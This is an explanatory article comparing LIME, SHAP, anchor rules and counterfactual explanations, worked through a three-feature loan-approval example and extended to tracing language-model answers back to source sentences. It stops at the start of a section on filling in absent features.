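# LIME and SHAP feature contributions compared with rule-based and contrastive explanations

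## Three ways to explain one prediction

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both assign each input a signed number that shows how far it pushed the prediction up or down. Rule-based explanations instead give a short rule that was enough to determine the prediction, and contrastive explanations describe a change to the input that would have led to a different prediction.

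Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why. The bank could answer that existing debts counted most against the application, a recent change of job counted a little against it, and a long tenancy counted slightly in its favour. A contribution list presents this kind of answer numerically, giving each feature a signed number and ordering the features by the size of those numbers. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrated the form with a model that estimates whether a passenger on the Titanic survived. The estimate was 32 percent with no facts about the passenger and 67 percent for one particular woman. Her sex accounted for the rise, while her third-class ticket lowered the estimate and her being an adult lowered it very slightly.

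The bank could also answer with a rule. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained a model on loans from the Lending Club website and found the rule that if an applicant's FICO score (a common American credit score) is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan, meaning late payment or default. They call a rule an anchor if changes to the other features almost never alter the prediction while the rule's conditions hold. An applicant with a score of 620 learns that, at least for scores in this range, the rest of the application hardly affects the prediction.

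The bank could instead describe a change that would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed version of the input, usually close to the original, that gets a different prediction. It is one kind of contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this outcome and not that one?"

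All of these answers can be true of the same refusal. A contribution list divides the prediction into amounts, an anchor describes a group of cases that get the same prediction, and a counterfactual gives one case that gets a different prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) therefore use "attribution" only for splitting one prediction into an amount per feature, and "explanation" as a wider term that also covers rules and counterfactuals.

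### The basic terms

A feature is one input to a model, such as an applicant's income or the presence of a word in an email. An explanation can use different features from the model's. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, notes that a text classifier may use word embeddings, strings of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. LIME's explanations instead use the presence or absence of whole words. For photographs, they use patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

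A black-box model is one that the explainer can only query, by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. The model may be too complex for anyone to follow, or its owner may keep its workings secret. A method that needs only inputs and outputs is model-agnostic, so it works on any model. LIME, anchors and the general version of SHAP are all model-agnostic. Štrumbelj and Kononenko pointed out that organisations replace their models, often with models of a different type, and that a general method spares staff from learning a new kind of explanation each time. It also lets them compare how two models treat the same case. However, a model-agnostic method has to infer everything from the inputs it tries.

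A local explanation covers one prediction, not the whole model. Local explanations are useful because a model too complex to summarise may still behave simply around a single case. According to the LIME paper, a feature that matters a great deal across all predictions may not matter for the one in question, and vice versa. The distinction between local explanations and global ones, which cover the whole model, is not always clear. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) list SHAP among their examples of global methods in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, and analysts do often average its numbers over many predictions. But Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined those numbers for one prediction at a time in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP.

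An explainer probes a black box by feeding it perturbations, which are altered copies of the input, and measures how the output changes. LIME deletes words from a text and greys out patches of a photograph. Values in a table are harder to remove, because most models cannot accept an application with the income left blank. To estimate what the model would do without the income, the explainer has to substitute another income, which it takes from a set of examples called the background data.

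The choice of background data matters because a contribution is always a difference from a reference point. Sarpong and Commey list several common ones, including an input of all zeros, the population average, and a random draw from the training data. American lenders faced the same choice without any machine learning. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to select its reasons. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Those averages differ, so the same applicant with the same score can receive different reasons depending on the comparison group.

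### The loan example

A single small model will serve to compare the methods number by number. It has three features: the applicant's income, the payment record and the age of the account. The model approves an application if the income is at least 40,000 and, in addition, either the applicant has no missed payment or the account is older than five years. Approval is a score of 1 and refusal a score of 0. Let I be 1 if the income is at least 40,000, N be 1 if there is no missed payment, and L be 1 if the account is older than five years; each is 0 otherwise. Then

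score = I × (N + L − N × L).

The bracket equals 1 when at least one of N and L is 1, and 0 when neither is.

Each of the three conditions holds for half of all applicants, independently of the other two, so each of the eight possible combinations applies to one applicant in eight.

| Income at least 40,000 | No missed payment | Account older than five years | Score | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
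| yes | yes | yes | 1 | P |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | |
| yes | no | no | 0 | |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | |
| no | yes | no | 0 | |
| no | no | yes | 0 | R |
| no | no | no | 0 | |

Three of the eight combinations lead to approval, so the average score is 3/8, or 0.375. This equals the chance of a sufficient income, 1/2, times the chance of meeting at least one of the other two conditions, 3/4.

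The model refuses applicant R, who has a low income, a missed payment and a long-standing account. It approves applicant P, who meets all three conditions.

The rule includes an "or" because "or" causes problems for explanation methods. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed this with the expression "1 OR 1", which has the value 1. If either 1 is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so a method that hides one feature at a time would give neither any importance, although together they determine the result. Applicant P is in this position because the clean payment record and the long account each satisfy the bracketed condition on their own.

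Treating the three conditions as independent is a simplification. Among real applicants, a low income and a missed payment would probably go together, so an explainer would have to choose whether to draw replacement values for income from all applicants or only from those with a similar payment record. Sarpong and Commey note that the two procedures are sure to give the same contributions only when the features are independent. They do give the same contributions in the loan example, which removes one source of disagreement between methods and makes the others easier to see. The table also shows the whole model, so readers can check each explanation against what the model does, which users of a real black box cannot do.

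### Where the methods came from

General methods for explaining single predictions date from 2008, when Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, and separately Lemaire and colleagues, measured how a prediction changed as they varied one feature at a time. The "1 OR 1" example was an argument against that approach. In 2009 Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a co-author proposed looking at every subset of the features instead, which was thorough but slow. The 2010 paper added a faster approximation by sampling and a theoretical basis in the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) presented a method of this kind for models that predict either numbers or categories. LIME, published in 2016, instead fits a simple model that imitates the black box near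 one input and takes the list from that model. A year later Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, the Shapley-based methods and several techniques for neural networks all produce explanations of one mathematical form, a sum of one amount per feature. They proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions they thought desirable for such a sum, and named the result SHAP. Counterfactual explanations entered the field the same year, when Wachter and colleagues wanted something that companies could give to people under European data-protection law without disclosing how their models work. Martens and Provost had earlier done something similar, looking for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as adult. In 2018 the three inventors of LIME introduced Anchors, partly as a criticism of LIME. They argued that a LIME list doesn't show the reader which other cases it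 applies to.

### Who reads the explanations

Dhar and colleagues sort the readers into four groups. Developers know the technology better than the business and want to find faults in the model. Operators, such as bankers, know the business better than the technology and have to decide what to do with the model's output. Auditors and compliance officers know something about both and check for fairness and legality. The people the model makes predictions about may know little about either, and want to understand or contest a decision. One person can belong to more than one group, as when a developer takes part in an audit.

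In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues use the example of a loan application to distinguish the lender's employee who deals with the customer from the senior staff who set the policy that the employee passes on. They also include earlier applicants, who may not know that their records were used to train the model. The interests of these people conflict. An applicant would like to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender may fear that applicants who know will game the system. According to *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025), the staff's concerns include understanding their own legal liability and being able to challenge improper recommendations from the system.

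Researchers agree less on which form of explanation suits which reader. Dhar and colleagues assign LIME and SHAP to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to bankers, auditors and customers. LIME's inventors had expected a short list of weighted features to suit lay people quite well. Wachter and colleagues doubted this, and thought it unclear how useful such local approximations were beyond debugging by experts. They started instead with the person who had been refused. An explanation might help that person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, or show them what would have to change for a better result next time.

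Legal requirements have so far differed between jurisdictions. An American lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, but under the CFPB commentary it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but describes more than four as unlikely to help. The resulting disclosure resembles the top of a feature contribution list with the numbers and signs removed.

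European law leans further towards counterfactual explanations. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer has a right to learn which personal data were used in the decision and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Providing the algorithm would not be enough, since the customer could not be expected to understand it.

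## How LIME builds its list

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, gets the black box's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to those predictions. The surrogate is a weighted sum of a few features, and LIME lists the weights as the features' contributions.

### The algorithm

LIME first translates the input into components that a person can recognise, each either present (1) or absent (0). It splits texts into words and photographs into patches, as before. For a table, the standard software divides each numerical column into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. A component might be "income between 28,000 and 40,000", which equals 1 for every copy whose income falls in the same bin as the applicant's. The original input is always a row of ones. LIME turns each row of ones and zeros back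 into a text, photograph or application before giving it to the black box.

The choice of components limits what the list can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so a list of patches cannot explain the label.

In the second step, LIME generates the copies. For texts and images, the 2016 method randomly picks how many components to keep, and then which ones. For tables, the software picks a bin for each column separately and then a value inside the bin. This ignores any connection between the columns, so the copies can include an applicant aged 20 whose account is 25 years old. The black box then scores every copy, usually with the probability of one class. The LIME package's documentation lists 5,000 copies as the default for tables. In 2016, running that many copies through a random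 forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so LIME gives each copy z a weight that depends on its distance D from the original x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

This function is the kernel, and σ is the kernel width. An unchanged copy has weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. It falls slowly when σ is large, so distant copies still count, but when σ is small only the nearest copies have any influence.

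LIME then looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is the black box's score for a copy, z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros, and g(z′) is the surrogate's score for it. The squared difference measures the surrogate's error on that copy, and π(z) weights errors near the original more heavily than errors far away. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any surrogate that uses more than K features, which limits the list to K features.

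Finding the best K features exactly would mean trying too many combinations, so the 2016 method uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that applies a penalty to every unit of weight. When the penalty is high enough, all the weights are zero, and as it falls, features enter the model a few at a time. LIME lowers the penalty until K features have entered. It then discards the Lasso weights, which the penalty has shrunk towards zero, and fits the K features again by ordinary weighted least squares.

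The current software no longer follows this procedure by default, though lasso remains an option. It adds features one by one if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise fits a model to all of them and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large weights. The objective allows many such variants. Sarpong and Commey treat Kernel SHAP, explained in the next section, as the same regression with a different kernel and no penalty.

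### The loan example

For applicant R, whom the model refuses, the three components are the low income, the missed payment and the long-standing account. A 1 means the copy keeps R's value. Only eight different copies exist, so it is simplest to use each once instead of sampling at random, and to keep all three features in the list.

| Low income | Missed payment | Long account | Score | Changes from R | Weight at 1/4 per change |
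|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/64 |

Suppose first that the kernel is flat, so all eight copies count equally. Least squares then gives each feature a weight equal to its average effect over the four settings of the other two. A low income turns an approval into a refusal in three of the four settings, so its weight is −0.75. A missed payment does so in only one setting, where the income is sufficient and the account is new, so its weight is −0.25. A long account turns a refusal into an approval in one setting, where the income is sufficient and there is a missed payment, so its weight is +0.25.

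R's income is too low for either of those last two settings. A long account would matter after one change to R, a higher income. A missed payment would matter only after two changes, because the account would also have to be new. A kernel that favours close copies should therefore reduce both weights, and reduce the missed payment's weight more.

In the last column of the table, each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by 1/4. For any one feature, the four settings of the other two now count 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/16, which add up to 25/16. The missed payment matters only in the setting that counts 1/16, so its weight is −1/25, or −0.04. The long account matters only in one setting that counts 1/4, so its weight is +4/25, or +0.16. The low income matters in every setting except one that counts 1/4, so its weight is −21/25, or −0.84.

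If the kernel narrows further, only the copies with a single change keep any influence. Raising R's income leads to approval, but removing the missed payment or making the account newer does not, so the weights approach −1, 0 and 0.

| Kernel | Low income | Missed payment | Long account | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.73 |
| Software default | −0.76 | −0.18 | +0.24 | 0.74 |
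| 1/4 per change | −0.84 | −0.04 | +0.16 | 0.84 |
| Very narrow | −1 | 0 | 0 | close to 1 |

The last column gives R², the share of the weighted variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. An R² of 1 would be a perfect match.

All four lists are correct least-squares fits for the same refusal. They differ because the kernel width determines which comparison a list describes, and a reader can't tell from the list which one that is. With the flat kernel, the list describes applicants in general, among whom a missed payment does count against approval. With the very narrow kernel, it covers only single changes to R's own application. If R wants to know whether clearing the missed payment would be enough, the 0 in the bottom row is the right answer and the −0.25 in the top row is misleading.

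### How local the default is

For tables, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The code, in the file *lime tabular*, measures distance between the rows of ones and zeros, so D² is the number of changed features. It also takes the square root of the kernel given above, which makes the weights fall more slowly. With three columns, each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by about 0.74, which is why the default list for R nearly matches the flat one.

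LIME's default width grows with the number of columns, so adding columns doesn't make the default more local. A copy that differs from the original in every column has a weight of exp(−1/(2 × 0.75²)), or about 0.41, however many columns the table has. A completely different applicant therefore counts about two-fifths as much as an exact copy of the person whose refusal LIME is supposed to explain.

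Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg worked out mathematically what this procedure computes. Their first analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), covers a simplified version of LIME applied to linear black boxes, where the right answer is known. They found that LIME's weights are proportional to the model's true slopes and that features the model doesn't use get a weight of about zero. But the ratio of weight to slope differs between features and depends on the width. For a model that computed 10 times one feature minus 10 times another, LIME gave the two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. When the researchers reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, though the first did not. They concluded that readers should not make too much of the size of the weights. They also found no principled way to choose the width.

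A second paper, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyses the software as people actually use it, though without the step that selects features. With enough copies the list settles on values given by an explicit formula. If the kernel is wide and each column has p bins, the weight of a feature is

p/(p − 1) × (average score when the feature is in the applicant's bin − average score overall).

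In the loan example, which has two bins per feature, the average score is 0.375, and the average among applicants with a missed payment is 0.25. The formula gives 2 × (0.25 − 0.375), or −0.25, the same as the flat kernel. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the default width is often large enough for this approximation to hold well, which makes the kernel redundant. (They state the default as slightly wider than it is in the code, but this makes little difference here.) When the kernel is redundant, a "local" explanation mostly compares the people in the applicant's bin with everyone else.

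Apart from random noise, LIME gives the same list to any two inputs that share all their bins, even if the model treats them differently. In the loan example, the income threshold of 40,000 is also the median income, so it falls on the edge of a bin. If the bank raised the threshold to 42,000, applicants earning 41,000 and 43,000 would usually share a bin. If both met the other requirements, the model would refuse the first and approve the second, but LIME would explain both decisions with the same numbers. The weights also depend on the number of bins. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's tests, on a linear model and an input near the middle of its range, going from four bins to five brought all the weights close to zero.

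Changing the width can reverse a weight's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this with a model trained on wine data. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found the same effect for the word "came" in a document. The word counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in its favour above 0.2. The default width for text is 25.

Users who want a more local answer cannot simply choose a tiny width, either. Exact least squares gives −1, 0 and 0 for applicant R, but the software adds a ridge penalty. At a width of 0.1, a single change multiplies a copy's weight by exp(−50), so the altered copies have almost no effect on the fit and the penalty pushes every feature's weight to zero. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, observed such an empty list at that width for a random forest trained on wine data. When they increased the width from 0.75 to 100, the ranking of the features changed.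 *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a trade-off at widths in between, where a wider kernel gives a worse local fit but a list that varies less from one run to the next. A later section covers this variation between runs.

### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested early on whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained product-review classifiers that were simple enough to read directly and used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did substantially worse on decision trees, where a single removal often doesn't change the prediction. The "or" in the loan model exposes the same weakness, which LIME avoids by removing several words at once.

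Their best-known experiments tested whether the lists help people notice a bad model. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94.0 percent of the test posts. LIME's lists showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject from outside the newsgroups, and the classifier was right on only 57.3 percent of them, hardly better than chance.

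They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It scored lower on the newsgroup test, at 88.6 percent, but higher on the new pages, at 69.0 percent, so anyone who went by test accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw six-word explanations for up to six documents and said which classifier would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the cleaned one, and did best with LIME's lists, especially when an algorithm had selected varied documents. They also did well with the simpler method that removes words one at a time, so much of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

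In a follow-up, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took each chain of workers just under 11 minutes in total. The classifier then did much better on the new web pages, which the workers did not know existed.

For the wolf and husky test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph had snow or a light background. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. After that, only 3 trusted the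 model, and 25 mentioned the snow.

This is good evidence that a list can expose a suspicious input, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Anybody would also recognise this fault once it was pointed out. A header word or a patch of snow is obviously irrelevant, but a bank employee who sees "income" at the top of a list has no comparable reason to be suspicious, even if the model uses income in a strange way.

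### What the list leaves out

The list also lacks information that would help a reader decide how far to rely on it, such as how well the weighted sum fits the model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be so irregular, even close to the input, that no weighted sum can imitate it faithfully. They suggested estimating the fit and showing it to the user. The software calculates R² and the surrogate's own prediction for the original input, but its list function returns only feature names and weights. The surrogate's prediction is worth checking because Garreau and von Luxburg proved in their simplified setting that it is generally wrong even for the input it is meant to explain.

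The flat-kernel surrogate happens to match the model's score of 0 for applicant R, but it is less accurate for nearby applicants. For someone with a sufficient income, a missed payment and a new account, it gives 0.5 where the model gives 0. For someone who fails all three conditions, it gives −0.25, a score the model can never produce. The weights −0.75, −0.25 and +0.25 don't show these errors.

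The list does not show how far from the input it applies, either, and even one that fits perfectly at the input can be wrong after a single change. With a very narrow kernel, R's long account has a weight of 0. If only R's income changes, rising above 40,000, the weight becomes +1, because the long account is now the only thing that makes up for the missed payment. An applicant who read the first list, found a better-paid job and then switched banks would lose the long account they needed for approval.

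### Tracing a language model's answer to its sources

Researchers now apply the same procedure to large language models. A user might give a model several documents and a question, and want to know which sentences the answer came from. *ContextCite* (2024) calls this task context attribution. Its method deletes random sets of sentences, measures how probable it is that the model would still generate the whole original answer, and fits a sparse linear surrogate to the results. A sentence's weight in the surrogate is its score. *TracLLM* (2025) points out that this is LIME with a flat kernel. The scores therefore correspond to the top row of the loan table. They are average effects over random incomplete versions of the documents, many of which differ greatly from the text the model read.

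The main practical difficulty is that every altered copy requires another run of a large model, which makes the 5,000 copies that are standard for tables impractical. *Jevidence* (2026) uses LIME as a baseline with 32 altered documents per question. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to conversations between users and AI agents, with 64 altered versions of each conversation. The conversations have a median of 77 sentences, so there are typically more weights to estimate than measurements. Many different lists would fit the data equally well, and the Lasso penalty selects one that keeps a few sentences and sets the rest to zero. A short list therefore doesn't mean that the model used only a few sentences. *TracLLM* found that LIME and ContextCite performed below the best methods at tracing answers to long documents. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution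 for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, try to avoid the repeated runs by training a separate explainer once for each language model. The explainer can then score the sentences of a new prompt without further queries to the model.

Deleting words also produces broken text unlike anything people write. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variations of the original instead. Its tests also show that closeness between texts is hard to define. The surrogate approximated the classifier best when the kernel combined two measures of distance, one based on shared words and the other on similarity of meaning.

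A more basic problem is that a language model may have learned in training what the documents say. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage stating that a certain command works in version 1 of a programming library. If the model has already learned this, it gives the same answer with or without the passage, so the passage scores close to zero even though it supports the answer. A system that drops low-scoring passages would discard the evidence a user needs to check the answer. The researchers measured this effect by comparing each method's ranking of passages before and after training the model on some of the relevant material. For ContextCite on Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.42, where 1 means identical rankings.

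Either the passage or the language model's memory is enough to produce the answer, just as either the payment record or the age of the account was enough in the loan model. LIME can detect this "or" in a loan application because some of its copies of the application change both features. But it cannot delete a language model's memory, so its sample never includes the copies that would reveal the passage's role.

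## How SHAP divides a prediction among the features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value to split the difference between one prediction and the model's average output into an amount for each feature. The result looks like a LIME list, but SHAP's amounts add up to the whole difference, while LIME's surrogate can be wrong even for the input it explains.

### The Shapley value

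In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked on how players who earn something together should divide it. This is hard because the amount one player adds depends on who is already there. For example, a driver adds a great deal to a delivery business if someone has already brought a van, and nothing otherwise. Shapley's solution has the players join one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase in earnings, and averages each player's credits over every possible joining order.

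SHAP treats the features as the players. A feature joins when the explainer takes its value into account, and the earnings are the model's output. This requires a value function v, a rule that says what the output is taken to be when only the features in some set S are known. When no features are known, v is the average output, and when all of them are known, it is the prediction itself. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

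φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds when the features in S are already known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both other features.

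### Applicant R

Applicant R has a low income, a missed payment and a long-standing account, and the model refuses the application with a score of 0. The value function averages the model's score over all applicants' values for any feature not yet known.

| Features known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.375 |
| low income | 0 |
| missed payment | 0.25 |
| long account | 0.5 |
| low income and missed payment | 0 |
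| low income and long account | 0 |
| missed payment and long account | 0.5 |
| all three | 0 |

For example, if only the missed payment is known, approval requires both a sufficient income and a long account. One applicant in four has both, so the expected score is 0.25. If only the long account is known, approval depends on income alone, so the expected score is 0.5.

The three features can join in six orders. Each row below shows how much the expected score changes as each feature joins.

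| Order | Low income | Missed payment | Long account |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, payment, account | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| income, account, payment | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| payment, income, account | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
| payment, account, income | −0.5 | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| account, income, payment | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 |
| account, payment, income | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 |
| **Average** | **−0.417** | **−0.042** | **+0.083** |

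Apart from rounding, the averages add up to −0.375, which is R's score of 0 minus the average score. Low income brings the expected score to 0 whenever it joins, so its contribution is larger when the expected score was higher just before. The missed payment changes the expected score only when it joins first. LIME with the flat kernel gave −0.75, −0.25 and +0.25 for the same refusal. The signs match SHAP's, but the sizes differ because LIME compares R's values with the opposite ones, while SHAP compares them with an average that includes many applicants like R.

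That average is an odd reference point. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, read a SHAP list as explaining why the model gave this output instead of its average output, and they note that there may be no case with the average output. Every score in the loan example is 0 or 1, so R's list explains the difference from an average score that no applicant receives.

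### The uniqueness theorem

Many other rules would produce amounts that add up to −0.375. Lundberg and Lee argued for the Shapley value by naming three properties that a list of contributions should have.

Local accuracy means that the average output plus all the contributions equals the prediction. Missingness means that a component absent from the original input, such as a word that does not occur in the text, gets a contribution of 0. This property rarely matters for tables, where every applicant has a value in every column.

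Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, the feature's contribution must not fall. Suppose the bank stops accepting a long account in place of a clean payment record, so that the score becomes I × N. A missed payment now lowers the expected score by at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, and its contribution for R changes from −0.042 to −0.125. A method that moved this contribution towards zero would violate consistency.

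As published, Lundberg and Lee's theorem that only the Shapley values have all three properties leaves out a condition. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, a method that always adds the features in one fixed order. It has all three properties but does not produce the Shapley values. For applicant P, who meets all three conditions, adding income, then payment record, then account gives contributions of +0.375, +0.25 and 0. The clean payment record and the long account play identical parts in the model, but the payment record gets all the credit for meeting the bracketed condition because it is added before the account.

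A symmetry condition rules this out by requiring equal contributions for two features that add the same amount to every set of the other features. Lundberg and Lee believed that consistency already implied symmetry. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) found the mistake in their argument and proved a corrected theorem that includes symmetry. He also corrected the printed formula, which in some cases gave amounts that did not add up to the prediction. The correction does not change the Shapley values that people use. For P, these values are +0.458 for income and +0.083 each for the payment record and the account.

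The theorem also takes the value function v as given, so it determines how to divide the difference but not how to choose v. Sundararajan and Najmi list several choices of v from the literature, each with its own "unique" Shapley values. They found that these values differ so much that the claim of uniqueness loses its meaning.

### Estimating the values

The formula needs v for every subset of the features. Three features have 8 subsets, 10 have 1,024 and 30 have more than a billion. Each v is usually an average over background data, so one explanation with 10 features and 100 background examples takes about 100,000 runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features.

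Permutation sampling uses a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them. If the explainer draws the order payment, account, income for applicant R, it records contributions of −0.125, +0.25 and −0.5, respectively. It repeats this for other random orders and averages each feature's contributions. The estimates are right on average, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. For R's income, the typical error is about 0.03 after 10 orders and about 0.01 after 100.

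Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead obtains all the contributions at once from a regression like LIME's. It looks for the amounts φ that minimise

Σ π(S) × (v(S) − φ₀ − the sum of φⱼ over the features j in S)²,

where φ₀ is the average output. The weight, known as the Shapley kernel, is

π(S) = (M − 1) / [C × |S| × (M − |S|)],

and C is the number of subsets that have the same size as S. For the empty set and the full set the denominator is 0, so the weight is infinite. In practice the method requires an exact fit at these two points, which ensures local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with all subsets included, this regression returns the Shapley values.

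LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies close to the original, while the Shapley kernel gives more weight to subsets with very few or very many known features. With 10 features, a subset with one or nine known features has a weight of 0.1, and a subset with five has a weight of about 0.0014. The smallest and largest subsets are informative because a subset with one known feature shows what that feature does alone, and a subset missing one feature shows what that feature adds to all the others.

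With three features, the six subsets between the extremes all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression for applicant R returns −0.417, −0.042 and +0.083 again. The sum of these amounts and the base value matches the value function exactly when none or all of R's features are known, but not when only some are. Local accuracy does not guarantee a match in these intermediate cases. If only the missed payment is known, the sum is 0.333, while the value function gives 0.25. If the missed payment and the long account are known, the sum is 0.417, while the value function gives 0.5.

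For larger models, Kernel SHAP samples the subsets and is more likely to pick heavily weighted ones. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than permutation sampling to reach the same accuracy. The sampling error can still be considerable. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compared the standard software with near-exact values for 80 texts, allowing 1,000 samples for each. Kernel SHAP took between 3 and 20 seconds, and the largest error in a list was typically 0.05 to 0.10. The software's other sampling method took less than 2 seconds, with typical errors of 0.12 to 0.15. *Verified SHAP* (2026) points out that a single run doesn't indicate how large its error is.

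Researchers have improved the regression in several ways. The most effective change to the sampling has been to draw each subset together with its complement, the features it leaves out. *PolySHAP* (2026) explained why this helps by proving it equivalent to fitting a regression with an extra term for every pair of features. Other methods replace the weighted sum with a richer surrogate, such as a set of decision trees, and calculate that surrogate's Shapley values exactly. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) warns that if the surrogate cannot represent the model, the simplest of these methods may stay wrong however many times they query the model.

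TreeSHAP is a fast, exact method for models built from decision trees. It works through the trees' branches instead of listing subsets of features, and its running time is proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. It needs access to the trees, so it is not model-agnostic.

The calculation is even simpler for linear models. If the explainer fills in absent features independently, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If a model adds 2 points per £1,000 of income, income contributes −20 points for an applicant who earns £10,000 less than average.

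Exact calculation for other models generally depends on structure that an algorithm can exploit, according to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026). *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) showed that, when features are independent, efficient algorithms exist for several popular types of classifier, but the problem remains intractable for some other common types. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) found that the difficulty also depends on the value function and the distribution of the data. It has recently become feasible to compute exact values for neural networks of moderate size. The method in *Verified SHAP* took a little over five minutes on data with 25 features, where evaluating all 33 million subsets produced no result.

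Lundberg and Lee had earlier proposed a faster approximation for neural networks, Deep SHAP, which calculates contributions for small parts of a network and then combines them. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that Deep SHAP's results can depend on how the network arranges its arithmetic. For the product of three inputs, each equal to 1 with a reference value of 0, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network multiplies the first and second inputs first, Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the second and third, Deep SHAP gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although the product is the same.

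### Filling in the absent features

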